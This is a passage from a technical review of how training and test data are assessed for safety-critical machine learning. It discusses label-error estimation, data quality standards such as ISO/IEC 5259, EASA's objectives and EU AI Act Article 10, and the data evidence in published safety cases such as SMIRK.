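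However, one error in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with an error rate as high as 0.47%. At that rate, the algorithm would have missed about half of the cases the graders missed. Its detection rate would be about 86% instead of 92.1%, after also allowing for the few cases that both wrongly called positive. Wang and colleagues thought errors in the cases where the algorithm and graders agreed were unlikely to change the result much, but their sample is too small to show that.

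A stop-sign team with good evidence that its recogniser misses at most half of the signs that labellers overlooked could count a label error rate of 0.001 as 0.0005, which would allow about 105 misses. That evidence would have to come from checking images where the model and the label agree, which auditors rarely do. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, three epidemiologists re-scored images for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. They overturned 9 of the 44 labels that differed from the model's output and disagreed with 5 of the 20 negative labels that matched it. The sample of 20 is small, but it shows that a label can be wrong even when the model agrees with it.

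A model can also learn its labellers' mistakes and then score well against labels with the same flaws, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) measures this in speech recognition by counting how often a model repeats a wrong word from the reference transcript instead of the word in the recording. A driving team could do the same with signs that it knows its labellers have mislabelled. If the detector reproduces those errors on new images, the worst-case assumption is realistic.

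### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Repeat labelling works well against slips of attention. If two people mark stop signs independently, the overlap also gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose each finds 9,900 signs, and 9,801 of these are the same. The estimated total is 9,900² / 9,801 = 10,000, which implies that both people missed only one sign. But if another 50 signs are too faded for either person to see, the estimate is still 10,000 when the true total is 10,050. Volkov and colleagues similarly point out that majority votes reduce random errors but leave systematic bias in place.

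In their work on KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling strategies added more errors than they removed. Asking eleven people "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred errors. The best labels in that work used an average of 48 answers per box, from separate questions about whether the object was human and what it was doing. Annotators also tend to confirm whatever label they see. In the four-dataset study, Penquitt and colleagues found that showing a proposed class raised its share of the answers by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but not for KITTI.

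Agreement statistics summarise how consistent labellers are. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low value indicates a vague labelling rule or a hard task, but a high value doesn't show that the labels are right. The two programs that labelled MIMIC-CXR gave identical results for enlarged hearts in the audited set, so their kappa with each other would be 1, but each program's kappa with the radiologists was 0.011.

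Confident learning flags labels that may be wrong. Experts found problems in 41% of the ImageNet images it had flagged and 16% of the others, so checking only the flagged images saves effort but misses most of the problems. The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but a labeller is surely more likely to overlook a distant stop sign than a near one.

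Similar methods for object detection have the same weakness, because they can flag only objects that a detector has found. On KITTI pedestrians they missed up to 66% of the errors. In the four-dataset study, ranking unmatched detections by the detector's confidence beat three specialised methods on every dataset, but at its best setting on Cityscapes it found only 44% of the errors. Adding another sensor can help. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) combines laser measurements over successive frames to find unlabelled objects, and uncovered one error that an internal audit had missed.

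Expert adjudication gives the most reliable labels but covers few cases. Ye and colleagues had physicians calculate 50 scores, chosen from those where the original and recalculated labels differed most. The physicians agreed with the original label in 20% of cases and with the recalculated label in 74%. These figures show that the recalculated labels are better, but they can't be used as error rates for the whole benchmark because the cases were chosen for their large disagreements.

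AI models are cheaper adjudicators, but they disagree about what counts as an error. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one model confirmed 191 errors in a test set of human preferences between chatbot answers, but two other models both agreed on only 38 of them. In the ImageNet project, annotators shown a conflicting answer from GPT-4o accepted or incorporated it about half the time.

Many audits start from the model's failures because there are few to review. *Jais 3* reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had answered wrongly. This kind of review can remove failures caused by label errors but cannot reveal failures hidden by them, so it tends to raise scores. The stop-sign team may recheck its counted misses and discard those without a real sign, as long as it keeps the label error term in the bound. It should estimate that term from signs chosen without regard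 to the recogniser's answers, for example by looking up 10,000 mapped signs in the test recordings and counting how many the labellers overlooked.

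## Data quality standards, from ISO/IEC 5259 to aviation

The stop-sign team can look up 10,000 mapped signs to estimate how many signs its labellers overlooked, but it still has to decide how many is too many. A standard could require the team to check its labels (process), specify how to calculate the share of overlooked signs (measurement), or cap that share at, say, 0.1% (threshold). Existing standards, laws and official guidance contain many process requirements and some measurements, but leave nearly all thresholds to the developer.

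### ISO/IEC 5259

ISO and IEC published the five parts of ISO/IEC 5259 in 2024 and 2025. The series applies to any organisation that uses data for analytics or machine learning, whether or not safety is at stake. Part 1 is a 19-page introduction to terms and example uses, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024* (2024). Part 2 defines data quality characteristics and ways to measure them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling, and Part 5 covers how an organisation's leaders oversee the work.

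Organisations can buy certification to Part 3. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* describes the standard's requirements as generic and says that organisations can tailor the processes. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company manages data quality systematically, but it is little evidence about any one dataset.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) deals most directly with the data and lists 23 quality characteristics. Fourteen come from ISO/IEC 25012, an older standard for data in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this older standard was not written for training data. The nine additions include balance, relevance and representativeness. An organisation chooses the characteristics that matter for its purpose and writes requirements with numerical or qualitative acceptance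 criteria. The evidence is a data quality report that gives the requirements, the measurements and an assessment of whether the data meet the criteria.

Most of the measures are ratios,

$$X = \frac{A}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and $A$ is the number that meet it. For syntactic accuracy, $B$ counts the values that must have a valid form and $A$ counts those that do. For label completeness, $B$ is the number of samples and $A$ the number that have a label. If labellers marked every stop sign in a set of cropped images as "give way", the set would score 100% on both, because each image would have a label and "give way" is a valid one.

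Value occurrence completeness is closer to what AMLAS means by completeness. It compares how often each value occurs with how often it should. If the team expects $e_v$ images with value $v$ and has $o_v$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_v \min(o_v, e_v)}{\sum_v e_v}.$$

Suppose the team expects 50 images at each of four rain levels, but has only 10 in heavy rain and at least 50 at each of the other three. The score is 160/200, or 80%. But the team chooses the expected numbers, so if it never thought of snow, the lack of snowy images would not lower the score.

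Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) say in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that few organisations use these measures because the standards do not explain how to carry them out. For example, the standards give a formula for syntactic accuracy but no method for deciding whether a value is syntactically accurate. Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and a related standard. When a measure needs a reference, the software can learn it from a clean dataset.

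They tested the software by corrupting a table of hospital data. When they added typing errors to half the values in a column, syntactic accuracy fell by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced half the values with others from the same column, it fell by only 0.004, because the wrong values were still valid. A measure based on relations between columns fell by 0.89 after the same replacement. A team with a stop-sign dataset could similarly check its labels against a map.

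A second experiment shows why one pass mark would not work for all the measures. Jung and colleagues trained a classifier on 745,380 synthetic patient records to predict falls, then damaged the test data in realistic ways.

| | Undamaged | 5% of cells damaged | 50% of cells damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's AUC | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| Values within the valid range | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
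| Syntactic accuracy | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| Records with no missing values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0.96, data with 5% damage would fail on the range measure, while data with 50% damage would pass on syntactic accuracy. Even the undamaged data would fail on the last measure because every record lacked some value, although the classifier worked as intended on that data.

The measures of balance for images, such as those for brightness and resolution, require only the data. The representativeness ratio requires an expert's judgement because it depends on a comparison with a population outside the dataset, and Jung and colleagues conclude that software cannot yet calculate it. ISO/IEC published Part 2 in November 2024, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its adoption as a European standard in 2025.

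### A lifecycle for datasets

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 automotive specification, treats a dataset much like an engineered component. Its dataset lifecycle consists of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

For the stop-sign detector, the safety analysis might find that having too few images of signs partly covered by leaves could cause the detector to miss signs in June. The team would write a requirement for 500 such images, plan where and when to record them, and then collect and label them. Verification would check that the dataset contains the 500 images, while validation might show that 500 was too few. AMLAS calls the first of these checks "validation", so a team that follows both documents should define the word in its safety case. Maintenance would include adding images when the signs or the roads change.

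The specification also links the data to the design of the whole car. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, explains that the team must report any part of the input space where the learned component does not meet its safety requirements. If the team cannot get enough images of heavy rain to show that the detector works in it, the car's designers may have to slow the car or keep it off the road in those conditions. Restricting the car is safer than accepting a written justification for the missing data, but it works only for gaps the team has found.

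A guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) distinguishes two properties that are often confused elsewhere. Coverage of datasets means that there is enough data for each case the developers have distinguished. Uniformity of datasets means that cases occur in the data about as often as they do in operation. Coverage corresponds to completeness with a minimum amount of data for each case, and uniformity corresponds to representativeness. A single dataset may be unable to provide both, for the same reasons that the stop-sign detector was given two test sets.

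AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) applies the guideline to fictional systems, including one that recognises objects in road scenes. Before considering any data, it assesses the "sufficiency of problem domain analysis", or whether the developers have understood the problem well enough to list the right cases. AMLAS largely leaves that question to the report that justifies the data requirements. Giving the analysis its own heading makes it harder to skip, although the list of cases may still be incomplete.

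### EASA's objectives for data

Among safety-critical industries, aviation has the most detailed official guidance on data. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) sets objectives for applicants and describes the "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept.

The applicant first defines the parameters of the component's operational design domain and their ranges (objective DA-03). For a camera, these can include weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The applicant then writes data quality requirements (DA-04) covering relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the datasets. The applicant must also validate the requirements (DA-07). The anticipated evidence for the list of parameters is a review by experts in the component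 and in the aircraft system that will contain it. EASA relies on expert judgement at the same point as AMLAS.

A second group of objectives covers the work on the data:

| Objective | Subject |
|---|---|
| DM-01 | Collecting the data |
| DM-02 | Labelling them |
| DM-03 to DM-05 | Preparing them for use |
| DM-06 | Dividing them into training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verifying them |
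| DM-08 | Checking that the verification was sufficient |

If an applicant wants to reuse an approved function at another airport, the objectives for collecting, labelling and verifying data apply again, to account for differences in the operating domain. This is stricter than the common hospital practice of installing a sepsis model without local validation. However, EASA expects no new parameters and no change to the data quality requirements. A runway detector approved in Dubai might have no parameter for snow, and an applicant who took that expectation literally could fail to add one for Oslo.

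For a model bought ready-made, the data quality requirements apply to the test set. The applicant may have no access to the training data, so the case for the model depends heavily on testing, which leaves little room for error in the test set.

EASA also suggests that less critical applications could have some overlap between the training and test data. Suppose a tenth of the test images are also in the training set, and the detector finds every sign in them. If it misses 5% of signs in new images, the test will show a miss rate of 4.5%. An applicant who allows this overlap should at least report the result without the shared images.

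### Representative of what?

Under one of EASA's anticipated means of compliance, data are representative if the applicant sampled them according to the distribution prescribed for the inputs. EASA expects statistical tests as evidence but sets no numerical limits. In their work on aircraft collision avoidance, Stefani and colleagues propose some limits of their own. They divide each parameter's range into bins and compare the target distribution $P$ with the observed one $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

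$$D = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They describe these limits as engineering guidance, not regulation.

Their simulation data for the relative altitude of two aircraft filled about 90% of the bins, but the divergence was 1.04. Most of the samples lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much broader. However, the researchers assumed a normal distribution as the target to demonstrate the method. A real applicant would need flight records, or another good reason, to show that the target was right.

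A second measure, Cramér's V, seems to give a milder verdict. It is defined as

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared statistic and $n$ the number of samples. The reported value for altitude is 0.17, which counts as "good". However, the reported values appear to be too small. For the time to closest approach, $V$ is 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million samples, which makes $\chi^2$ no more than about 3. With 100 bins, chance alone would produce about 99, yet the paper reports that the chi-squared test rejected these data. An extra division by 99 under the square root would explain the discrepancy. Undoing it would raise the value for altitude to about 1.7, well past the proposed failure limit of 0.4.

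The slip matters beyond this paper because, as long as regulators specify neither the measure nor the limit, applicants have to choose both, and an assessor has to check each choice from scratch. An earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace used pass/fail tests for the same purpose and found that a test could reject data that visibly matched the target.

### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA commissioned a study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for meeting objectives like these. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the two-year project, which had three tasks. The first covered the completeness and representativeness of data, including rare corner cases, and the other two covered how well models generalise and how robust they are. The study has ended, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework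 for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods applicants should use.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are jointly developing ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for data as this work progresses. EUROCAE invited public comments in August 2025, in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

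EASA is also still revising its own documents. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of regulators that September, EASA (2026) still called the third issue a proposal.

The same was true of NPA 2025-07, EASA's rulemaking proposal of November 2025. On the proposal's page, EASA describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, describes the proposal's requirements as high-level and technology-neutral. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. An applicant in late 2026 therefore has a detailed list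 of objectives for data, but neither a finished industry standard nor final rules.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

NPA 2025-07 responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that includes Article 10, which covers data for high-risk systems. The article requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" given the system's intended purpose. In slides on the proposal, EASA also quotes the article's requirement to examine data for biases likely to affect health and safety.

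The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without these qualifications. Taken literally, that would have ruled out even MNIST, the cleanest of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues audited. The final wording is achievable but vague. A team can nearly always pay another person to check the labels, so somebody has to decide when further checking is no longer reasonably "possible". The article neither qualifies nor defines relevance.

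A supporting standard could make the wording more precise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing one on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284. If the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, developers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Adopting ISO/IEC 5259-2 as a European standard does not by itself create this presumption.

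The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later. The original text applied Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed amendments, including a delay to the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

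Article 10 applies to makers of cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the safety laws for those industries. Regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws. EASA's proposal is the first step in doing so for aircraft.

### The same words with different meanings

A safety case may cite several of these documents, but they sometimes use the same term with different meanings. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), for example, defines relevance in the context of ISO/IEC 5259 as suitability for a target problem, which is broader than its meaning in AMLAS.

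| | Relevance | Representativeness | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The data come from the intended environment and equipment, or close to it | Not one of the four properties | Every listed condition appears | Measurements and labels are close enough for the safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | The data suit the target problem | The data reflect the target population | Mostly, that values and labels are present | Values are valid, correct and within range |
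| EASA's concept paper | The data support the intended use | The data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs | The data span the operating domain, including combinations | The applicant specifies it |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Required, without a definition | "Sufficiently" | As far as possible, for the intended purpose | Free of errors, as far as possible |

Completeness is the term most likely to mislead. A report under ISO/IEC 5259 could truthfully give a label completeness of 100% for a dataset recorded entirely in summer. Using that figure as evidence of completeness in an AMLAS argument would support the wrong claim. EASA's own usage is not fully consistent. Objective DA-04 lists relevance separately from completeness and representativeness, but the anticipated means of compliance explains relevance as those two properties.

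The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, February 2026) uses different definitions again. It defines data as accurate if they have enough detail for their intended use, and as having integrity if they are correct, true and unaltered. Labelling a stop sign "give way" would be a failure of accuracy under AMLAS but of integrity under the club's guidance. The simplest way to avoid this confusion is to state the claim in full, such as "every listed level of rain appears in the verification data", without using the disputed word.

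The club's guidance starts from harm, which general quality standards tend not to do. For each property, analysts ask what hazard would follow if the data lost it. If images lost resolution, for instance, distant signs might shrink to a few pixels and the car might brake too late. The confidence required in the data depends on how much the data contribute to the risk. The guidance covers all safety-related data, from railway layouts to radiation doses, and the club lists more material on machine learning as future work.

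### Who decides how much is enough

| Document | Main content | Who sets the thresholds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Measures and management processes | The organisation that uses the data | Published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset lifecycle | The developer, who must justify them | Published |
| AIST guideline | Quality attributes and ways to assess them | The developer | Published |
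| EASA's concept paper | Objectives and expected evidence | The applicant, if EASA agrees | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development and assurance process | Open until the text is final | Draft |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Legal duties on data | The developer at first, then authorities and courts | In force, with application dates subject to amendment |
| Data Safety Guidance | Properties, principles and objectives | The organisation, unless a regulator decides | Version 4.0 published |

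A developer can conform to such documents and still have inadequate data. The stop-sign team could hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 5259-3, keep records for every step of the dataset lifecycle and report full label completeness, yet still have no images of snow. Jung and colleagues similarly argue that a formula for counting accurate values only moves the problem to another level if there is no way to recognise which values are accurate.

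Standards bodies have good reason to leave thresholds open, because the same data can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. The club points out that data timely enough for one purpose may be too old for another, and ISO/IEC ties acceptance criteria to how the organisation will use the data. A universal cap of 0.1% on label errors would be needlessly strict for a model that sorts holiday photographs, but too lax for a recogniser that may miss at most 0.05% of signs, because label errors can hide missed signs.

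EASA can add that applicants must verify the trained model as well as meet the data objectives, so good records cannot make up for poor performance in a test. This answers the criticism for training data but not for test data, because a test set without snow can make a poor detector look good.

The case against universal numbers is therefore sound, but a standard could still specify how developers should derive their own. It could require a calculation for each data requirement that affects a safety target, like the one Kläs and colleagues made for label errors. An assessor could then check the arithmetic and its assumptions instead of weighing one expert's opinion against another's.

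## What published safety cases have offered as data evidence

Standards leave nearly all thresholds to the developer, so the best way to learn how much data developers consider enough is to read their safety cases. Few are public, and most of those describe research demonstrators. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) found in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that their industry partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to confidential industrial ones, which could be much better or much worse.

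### SMIRK: emergency braking in a simulator

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies it from a camera image as a pedestrian or not. An autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, treats objects it reconstructs badly as unlike the training data and rejects them. The operating domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even for this small domain, the safety case needed all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

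Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements: seven each for relevance and completeness, and three each for balance and accuracy. They adapted most of them from an earlier study of pedestrian detection, and replaced the word "sufficient" in the completeness requirements to make them more specific. For example, one requires images of pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Their evidence that these were the right requirements was a formal inspection of the document by reviewers from the project's own organisations.

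The team generated all the data with scripts. Each of eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios that vary the figure's speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios contain cones, spheres and other shapes that should not make the car brake.

The evidence for relevance was a review of the scripts and a manual check of some images. SMIRK also operates in the simulator, which makes this evidence stronger than it may seem. Accuracy was also easy to show, since the simulator supplies the exact outline of every figure. The team supported completeness with plots of the distances, the positions of pedestrians in the image and the shapes of their bounding boxes.

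For balance, the team compared the figures with Swedish accident statistics:

| | Population | All accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

Borg and colleagues aimed to match the shares in the fatal accidents column, then raised the share of women for fairness. They gave a reason for their target, which is rare in these cases, but matching the column for all accidents would have required more than twice as many children. With eight human figures, the shares could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and one boy represents everyone under 20.

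### Where SMIRK's data fell short

Borg and colleagues published both their requirements and the scripts that generated the dataset, so a reader can compare them. One requirement covers pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but the scripts use only speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second, so the dataset contains no stationary pedestrians. Borg and colleagues offered the variety of bounding-box shapes as evidence for this requirement, which could not show that stationary pedestrians were missing. SMIRK did brake in the three system tests with a stationary pedestrian.

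A more serious gap comes from how the team divided the data. To keep the three datasets independent, it used different pedestrian figures in each: two men and a woman in the development data, a man and a woman in the internal test data, and a woman, a child and a male construction worker in the verification data. This makes the test fair, because the model never saw the people it was tested on, but it also means the model learned from no children or construction workers. The requirement to represent all types of pedestrian is met only by the three datasets together, and the accident comparison also used the combined data.

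In the verification results, adding the autoencoder cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 4,255 to 7,017. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the increase. His misses rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000 images, while the woman's rose from 74 to 87. The most likely explanation is that the autoencoder's training data included nobody in work clothes, so it treated him as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so an error in a single frame could stop the car from braking for him. The car braked in all four of the basic system tests that included him, but that is a small sample.

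Borg and colleagues conclude that the model met all its requirements. One requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system shall not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. SMIRK's measured failure rate with the autoencoder was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the requirement's.

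The average also hid poor performance on pedestrians partly outside the image, 22% of whom the full system missed. The system is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and a robustness requirement extends the performance limits to every situation in the operating domain. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour and described it as expected.

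Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic images without pedestrians have very little variety, because a simulated scene contains only what somebody adds to it. About 2% of the development images were of this kind, which is within the 0–10% that the network's supplier recommends in its training tips. They consider how to write requirements for such images an open question. They have not analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real car, but they expect the data management stage to be among the parts that would change most.

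### Wildfires, road signs and trains

The ACTIONS project applied AMLAS to satellite images. According to the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, one component runs on a satellite and alerts emergency services to active fires, while another on the ground maps burnt areas. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues wrote the safety case for wildfire alerts with engineers from Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company. The main hazards are missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place.

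The University of York's *Assuring autonomy in space* describes tests of the finished wildfire component on the target hardware in a simulated environment, across a set of operational scenarios. Whether those scenarios resemble real fires closely enough remains a matter of judgement. The team also found that the AMLAS documents helped to build trust with customers, but customers can trust a well-presented argument even when its data are inadequate.

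In a worked example published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a road-sign detector. The data requirements and the answers to them are nearly the same as those for DR1 to DR5, including the different camera and the German roads. Hawkins adds that the dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes and that the team set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. He does not say whether images of the same physical sign stayed together in that split, whereas Borg and colleagues kept frames from one video on the same side when they divided their development data.

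To make up for the shortage of heavy-rain images, the team used generative AI to simulate rain and glare, and simple mathematical models to simulate fog. It then checked a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy. This check can catch absurd images, but it can't show whether the detector would do as well in real rain. Hawkins also doesn't say how many heavy-rain images would have been enough.

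*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) summarises the safety argument developed by safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless trains. The argument rests on tailored processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Data adequacy is not a separate part of the argument, although Thomas and Conrad note that developers document most perception requirements only implicitly, in the datasets.

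The safe.trAIn safety case discusses a 2022 proposal by other researchers to divide the operating domain into many small "micro" domains, then check that the training data represent each one and that the model performs well in it. safe.trAIn's safety objective is a 1% probability of failure when the system is needed. By the rule of three, supporting that at 95% confidence takes about 300 independent tests without a failure. Achieving the same assurance in each of 100 micro domains would take about 30,000 tests, and the team would still have to judge where to draw the boundaries between domains.

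### Using data metrics to find weak spots

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used data metrics to look for failures. They choose a metric, add test data until the metric reaches a target, and then check whether the model performs worse. A drop in performance counts as success because the new data have exposed a weakness.

Sahu and Carlan measured how many pairs of labels were covered by the test data for a network that marks railway tracks in images. The data covered 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%, which would have looked excellent in a safety case. But the images showed only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, and the list of labels had no entry for fog. When they added synthetic fog, the network's score for overlap with the correct track area fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

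In a second experiment, a stop-sign recogniser missed 3.3% of signs in the original images and 32.6% after the researchers added synthetic snow. When a monitor rejected unfamiliar inputs, the recogniser missed 7.9% of signs in the remaining snowy images. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the images the monitor rejected.

Sahu and Carlan generated images to produce every missing pair of neuron activations, and the recogniser missed 98.3% of the signs in them. A high miss rate does not by itself show that the images are useful tests, because almost any sufficiently damaged image lowers performance, including a completely black one. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that a team should filter the suggested data by how likely the conditions are in real life, and that further research must show whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

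### How healthcare manufacturers judged AMLAS

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked two manufacturers how AMLAS compared with their own practice. One had built a system that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other had built one that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care. Each manufacturer took part in three one-hour workshops.

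Neither manufacturer set requirements for its data under the four properties, although both accepted the ideas behind them. Both obtained data from partner healthcare organisations, split it into development and test sets, and inferred safety largely from performance scores. The mammography company also ran its model on data from each new site and recalibrated the model if necessary, which arguably addresses relevance better than a written requirement would.

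The second manufacturer agreed with withholding verification data from the developers but called it "tricky", because additional data may be hard to obtain. It also warned that engineers could see safety documents as extra work that takes them away from their main job. The workshops left open which of the four properties should cover distribution shift.

Laher and colleagues conclude that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare if somebody writes supplementary guidance. They acknowledge that two manufacturers are a very small sample. The review was also not independent, because one co-author, Ibrahim Habli, helped to write AMLAS and three worked for health technology companies. The finding that neither manufacturer wrote data requirements is more informative than the favourable conclusion, since nobody involved had an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

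### What the teams measured and where the thresholds came from

Three of the cases give enough detail to compare their evidence for each property:

| | Borg and colleagues | Hawkins | Sahu and Carlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Script review and sample check | Reasons why the camera is comparable; removal of non-UK signs | Not assessed |
| Completeness | Distributions of distances, positions and box shapes | Analysis of images by condition, then synthetic additions | Share of label pairs covered |
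| Balance | Shares by age and sex | Class sizes, then merging and discarding | Not assessed |
| Accuracy | Simulator labels and sample check | Labeller training and sample check | Not assessed |

Most of the measurements were of completeness and balance, probably because a team can assess these by counting tagged images in the dataset. Relevance and accuracy require a comparison with something outside the dataset, such as the target camera or the true label, and for these the teams mostly gave reasons instead of measurements. None of the three safety cases reports a label error rate or a measurement of how far the data differ from real operating conditions.

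The thresholds come from different sources. SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it empirically, but their tests show that the model could reach 93%, not that 93% is safe. Their requirement for detection four seconds before a collision is better justified, because they checked it against braking distances. Hawkins explains how a team should justify the 0.90 score for road signs but does not do the calculation. Sahu and Carlan write that trusting target values found by experiment is "currently the only choice".

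safe.trAIn derived its 1% objective from a risk analysis, though specialists disagree about the right comparison. If train drivers make one error per thousand hours, the target for a perception system should be fairly strict. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit derivation of an accuracy requirement. It starts from a limit of one failure per 100 million hours for a car's lane-keeping function and works down to the lane detector. After allowing for errors that persist from frame to frame, it arrives at a maximum error rate of 2.7%, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. It then sets the requirement at 0.889, citing protection from the rest of the system and the results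 of offline validation. The lower requirement permits about four times as many errors, and the paper does not show the calculation behind the change.

All these thresholds apply to a model or a system. None of the cases derives a minimum number of images or a maximum label error rate from a safety target. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the team collected its dataset under rigorous requirements.

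## Can a dataset encode the intended behaviour?

Even if a team collects its dataset under rigorous requirements, as Shahbeigi and colleagues assume, the component it trains may do something nobody intended. The claim that it won't depends on an argument that safety cases seldom write out in full:

1. For every input in the operating domain there is a correct output, and people intend the component to give that output.
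2. The dataset samples those inputs adequately.
3. Apart from a few errors, the labels in the dataset are the correct outputs.
4. Training on such data produces a function that agrees with the intended one on nearly all inputs in the operating domain, including the dangerous ones.

Therefore the component behaves as intended.

This version of the argument is generous because it tolerates occasional mistakes. Failures at new hospitals, unlisted subgroups and overlooked signs all count against premises 2 and 3, but a team can often repair those faults with better data. Premises 1 and 4 can fail even when the data are good.

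### What people mean by a stop sign

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour to three causes: a complex environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to a machine that lacks their understanding of context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A human driver fills in the details along the way, but the developers of a self-driving car have to settle them in advance or leave them to the machine.

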